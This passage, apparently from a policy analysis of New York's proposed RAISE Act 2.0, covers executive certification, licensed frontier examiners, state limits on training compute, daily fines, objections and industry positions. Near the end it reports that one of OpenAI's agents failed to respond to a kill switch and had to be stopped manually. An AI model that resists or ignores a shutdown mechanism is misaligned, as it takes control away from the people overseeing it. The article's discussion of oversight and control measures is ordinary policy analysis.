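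A senior officer would have to certify the company's filings, according to PYMNTS. The Department of Financial Services already requires top executives at banks and insurers to sign yearly statements about cybersecurity. Having to sign gives one powerful person a reason to ask questions before a report is sent and makes it harder to claim later that nobody in charge knew, though it doesn't guarantee that the report is accurate.

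The bill would also create a new profession of licensed frontier examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. This goes further than the Illinois audit, which mainly checks whether a company followed its own framework. An examiner could also find that the framework itself was inadequate, even if the company had followed it.

Ben Snyder, who directs state policy at Encode AI, called this one of the most important provisions. He told StateScoop that regulators and the public now know mainly what companies choose to disclose, or what employees reveal at the risk of their careers. He said outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had limited access to information and only a few days for their review. He wants examiners who know enough that companies cannot "run circles around them". Encode also backed the first RAISE Act, so its support was predictable, but California's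 first year under SB 53 supports his complaint.

New York would struggle to find enough of these people. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge a company's tests work for the companies or used to, and former employees often still own stock. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool, while loose ones would undermine the examiners' independence. The state could start with a few experts from universities and nonprofit testing groups, but they would have to examine every covered company at least once a year, the interval PYMNTS reports for outside audits.

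### Limiting computing power

The bill would let DIGIT restrict the computing a company uses for training and for automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Neither the final law nor the June 2025 bill has a similar provision. The June 2025 bill would have banned some releases, but it did not limit what a company could train.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100 chips, each running at 40 percent of its top speed. Together they perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day and finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. If DIGIT cut the company to 50,000 chips, the run would take 58 days. The company's staff or outside examiners would have about a month more to finish testing the previous model.

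Better methods could cancel that gain. If the company's researchers, or its models, found a way to train an equally good model with half as many operations, the smaller number of chips would finish in the original 29 days. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover automated research as well as training, as the bill proposes.

Such a limit would be difficult to enforce because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions and run experiments. DIGIT would have to know what each group of chips was doing. Quarterly reports would give it a rough picture, probably too late to catch a run that takes a month. It would need current records from the company and someone able to check them.

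Most of those chips are also outside New York. A ban on selling models in New York if their developers had exceeded a computing limit would resemble California's pork law, which the Supreme Court upheld. An order capping the number of chips running in a Texas data center would be much harder to defend, because New York would be directly controlling work in another state.

Snyder defended the power by arguing that companies could develop models faster than safety measures can keep up. This is a reasonable argument for giving someone such a power, but a weaker one for giving it to New York, because the federal government could apply a limit in all fifty states. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power, though supporters of the state bill can reply that Congress has not passed it.

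The bill would make it easier for the attorney general to seek court orders, including orders that could keep a model out of New York. This would restore some of what Hochul removed in December 2025. A judge would also have better evidence than under the June 2025 bill, because the company would have a recent risk assessment and an examiner's opinion of it.

### What the fines would cost

PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, at $3 million a day, while the final law's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million in total. A first violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million now. After ten days, the new maximums would match those in the June 2025 bill ($10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat), and longer violations would exceed them.

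The effect would depend on the company's size. A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue takes in about $5.5 million a day, so a $3 million daily fine would consume more than half of it. One with $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day and could treat the fine as a moderate expense. The fine would be hardest on the laboratory with no revenue. If it spent $1 billion over three years, or about $0.9 million a day, even the fine for a first violation could more than double its daily costs.

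Daily fines suit continuing failures, such as a missing report, because they give the company a reason to correct the problem quickly. They also strengthen Jack Clark's 2025 complaint about large fines for technical mistakes. A company that left a section out of a filing and fixed it after three days could be fined up to $3 million under the new bill, three times the amount in the final law. A grace period that covered only paperwork errors would meet this objection.

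### The strongest objections

DIGIT may not have the staff to enforce the new bill, since it was still hiring people to run the first act in the autumn of 2026. It would have to license examiners, read quarterly reports on automation, judge when a risk had become serious and decide how much computing to allow. A mistake about computing limits could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company would sue. The legislature could raise the fees that developers pay, but it would still take time to find people with the right experience.

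In 2025, the threat that companies would leave New York was weak because the law required little that Europe did not. The threat is stronger now. A company that sells its models to New York's banks and law firms would probably keep doing business there, but it might close its local research office to weaken the state's claim to regulate its work.

The laboratories the spending test targets could avoid the law more easily, because they have no customers in New York to lose. If the new bill keeps the final law's requirement of a connection to New York, a laboratory without a product or an office there would have no obligations under it, however much it spent. Safe Superintelligence, the best-known example, announced offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv when it was founded in 2024. The spending test would therefore work best if California adopted it too.

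Congress might also override the bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would instead leave stricter state rules in place. Under a law like hers, RAISE Act 2.0 would be more valuable to New York than the first act, because the federal minimum would duplicate much of the original.

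Some safety researchers make the opposite complaint, that bills of this type are too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project were responding to a proposal Amodei published on 30 November, but their objection also applies to Gounardes's examiners. They argued that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so checking models one by one will fail. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". A state license would make such a stamp more convincing. DIGIT could limit computing, which partly addresses the objection, but it would probably base that decision on the same uncertain assessments.

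### How the industry has responded

No major developer appears to have taken a public position on RAISE Act 2.0. Anthropic's federal proposals are the best indication of what one would accept.

In October, Anthropic was promoting a draft bill that would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Those figures closely match New York's definition of catastrophic risk. The draft also included regular independent evaluations. But the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block a model, and no other agency could have ordered a company to stop releasing one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. DIGIT, by contrast, could limit computing on its own authority.

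Amodei's proposal of 30 November was closer to Gounardes's. He called for risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, evaluators with "employee-like access", and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful model could help build its successor. He said states should be largely free to adopt stronger protections. In the same post, he rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian governments might build advanced AI first. The same objection applies to a state computing limit, which would restrain only companies that do business in New York.

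Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's ideas but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed was its October draft, which would have overridden some state laws. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong legislation. S10731 could test that prediction, because it is a state bill with several of the measures Anthropic's chief executive says he wants, and the company would have to decide whether to support it.

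### Status and prospects

In early November, the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee, according to BKReader. New York's legislature normally finishes its regular business in June, so a bill introduced in late October had almost no chance of a vote in 2026. It will lapse at the end of December, when the legislature's two-year term ends. Gounardes and Wright would have to introduce it again, under a new number, after the new legislature convenes on 6 January 2027. The same applies to his two bills from May.

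They will have a more favorable political climate than Gounardes and Bores had in 2025. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress, and they report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of noise and electricity bills, so it doesn't show how many voters want limits on training.

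Hochul does not appear to have endorsed or opposed S10731. In September she said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reports. When she launched the Binghamton testing program on 10 November, she said the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word," according to a press release quoted by Engadget. That is a good argument for licensed examiners. A kill switch differs from a computing limit because the company would normally build and operate it. One of OpenAI's agents failed to respond to such a switch, and the company had to stop it manually, according to Tom's Hardware.

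Her remarks are bolder than her record, since she weakened the first bill largely to match California's law. If California adopts its panel's recommendations for independent testing and a shutdown power, she could support much of RAISE Act 2.0 to match California again.
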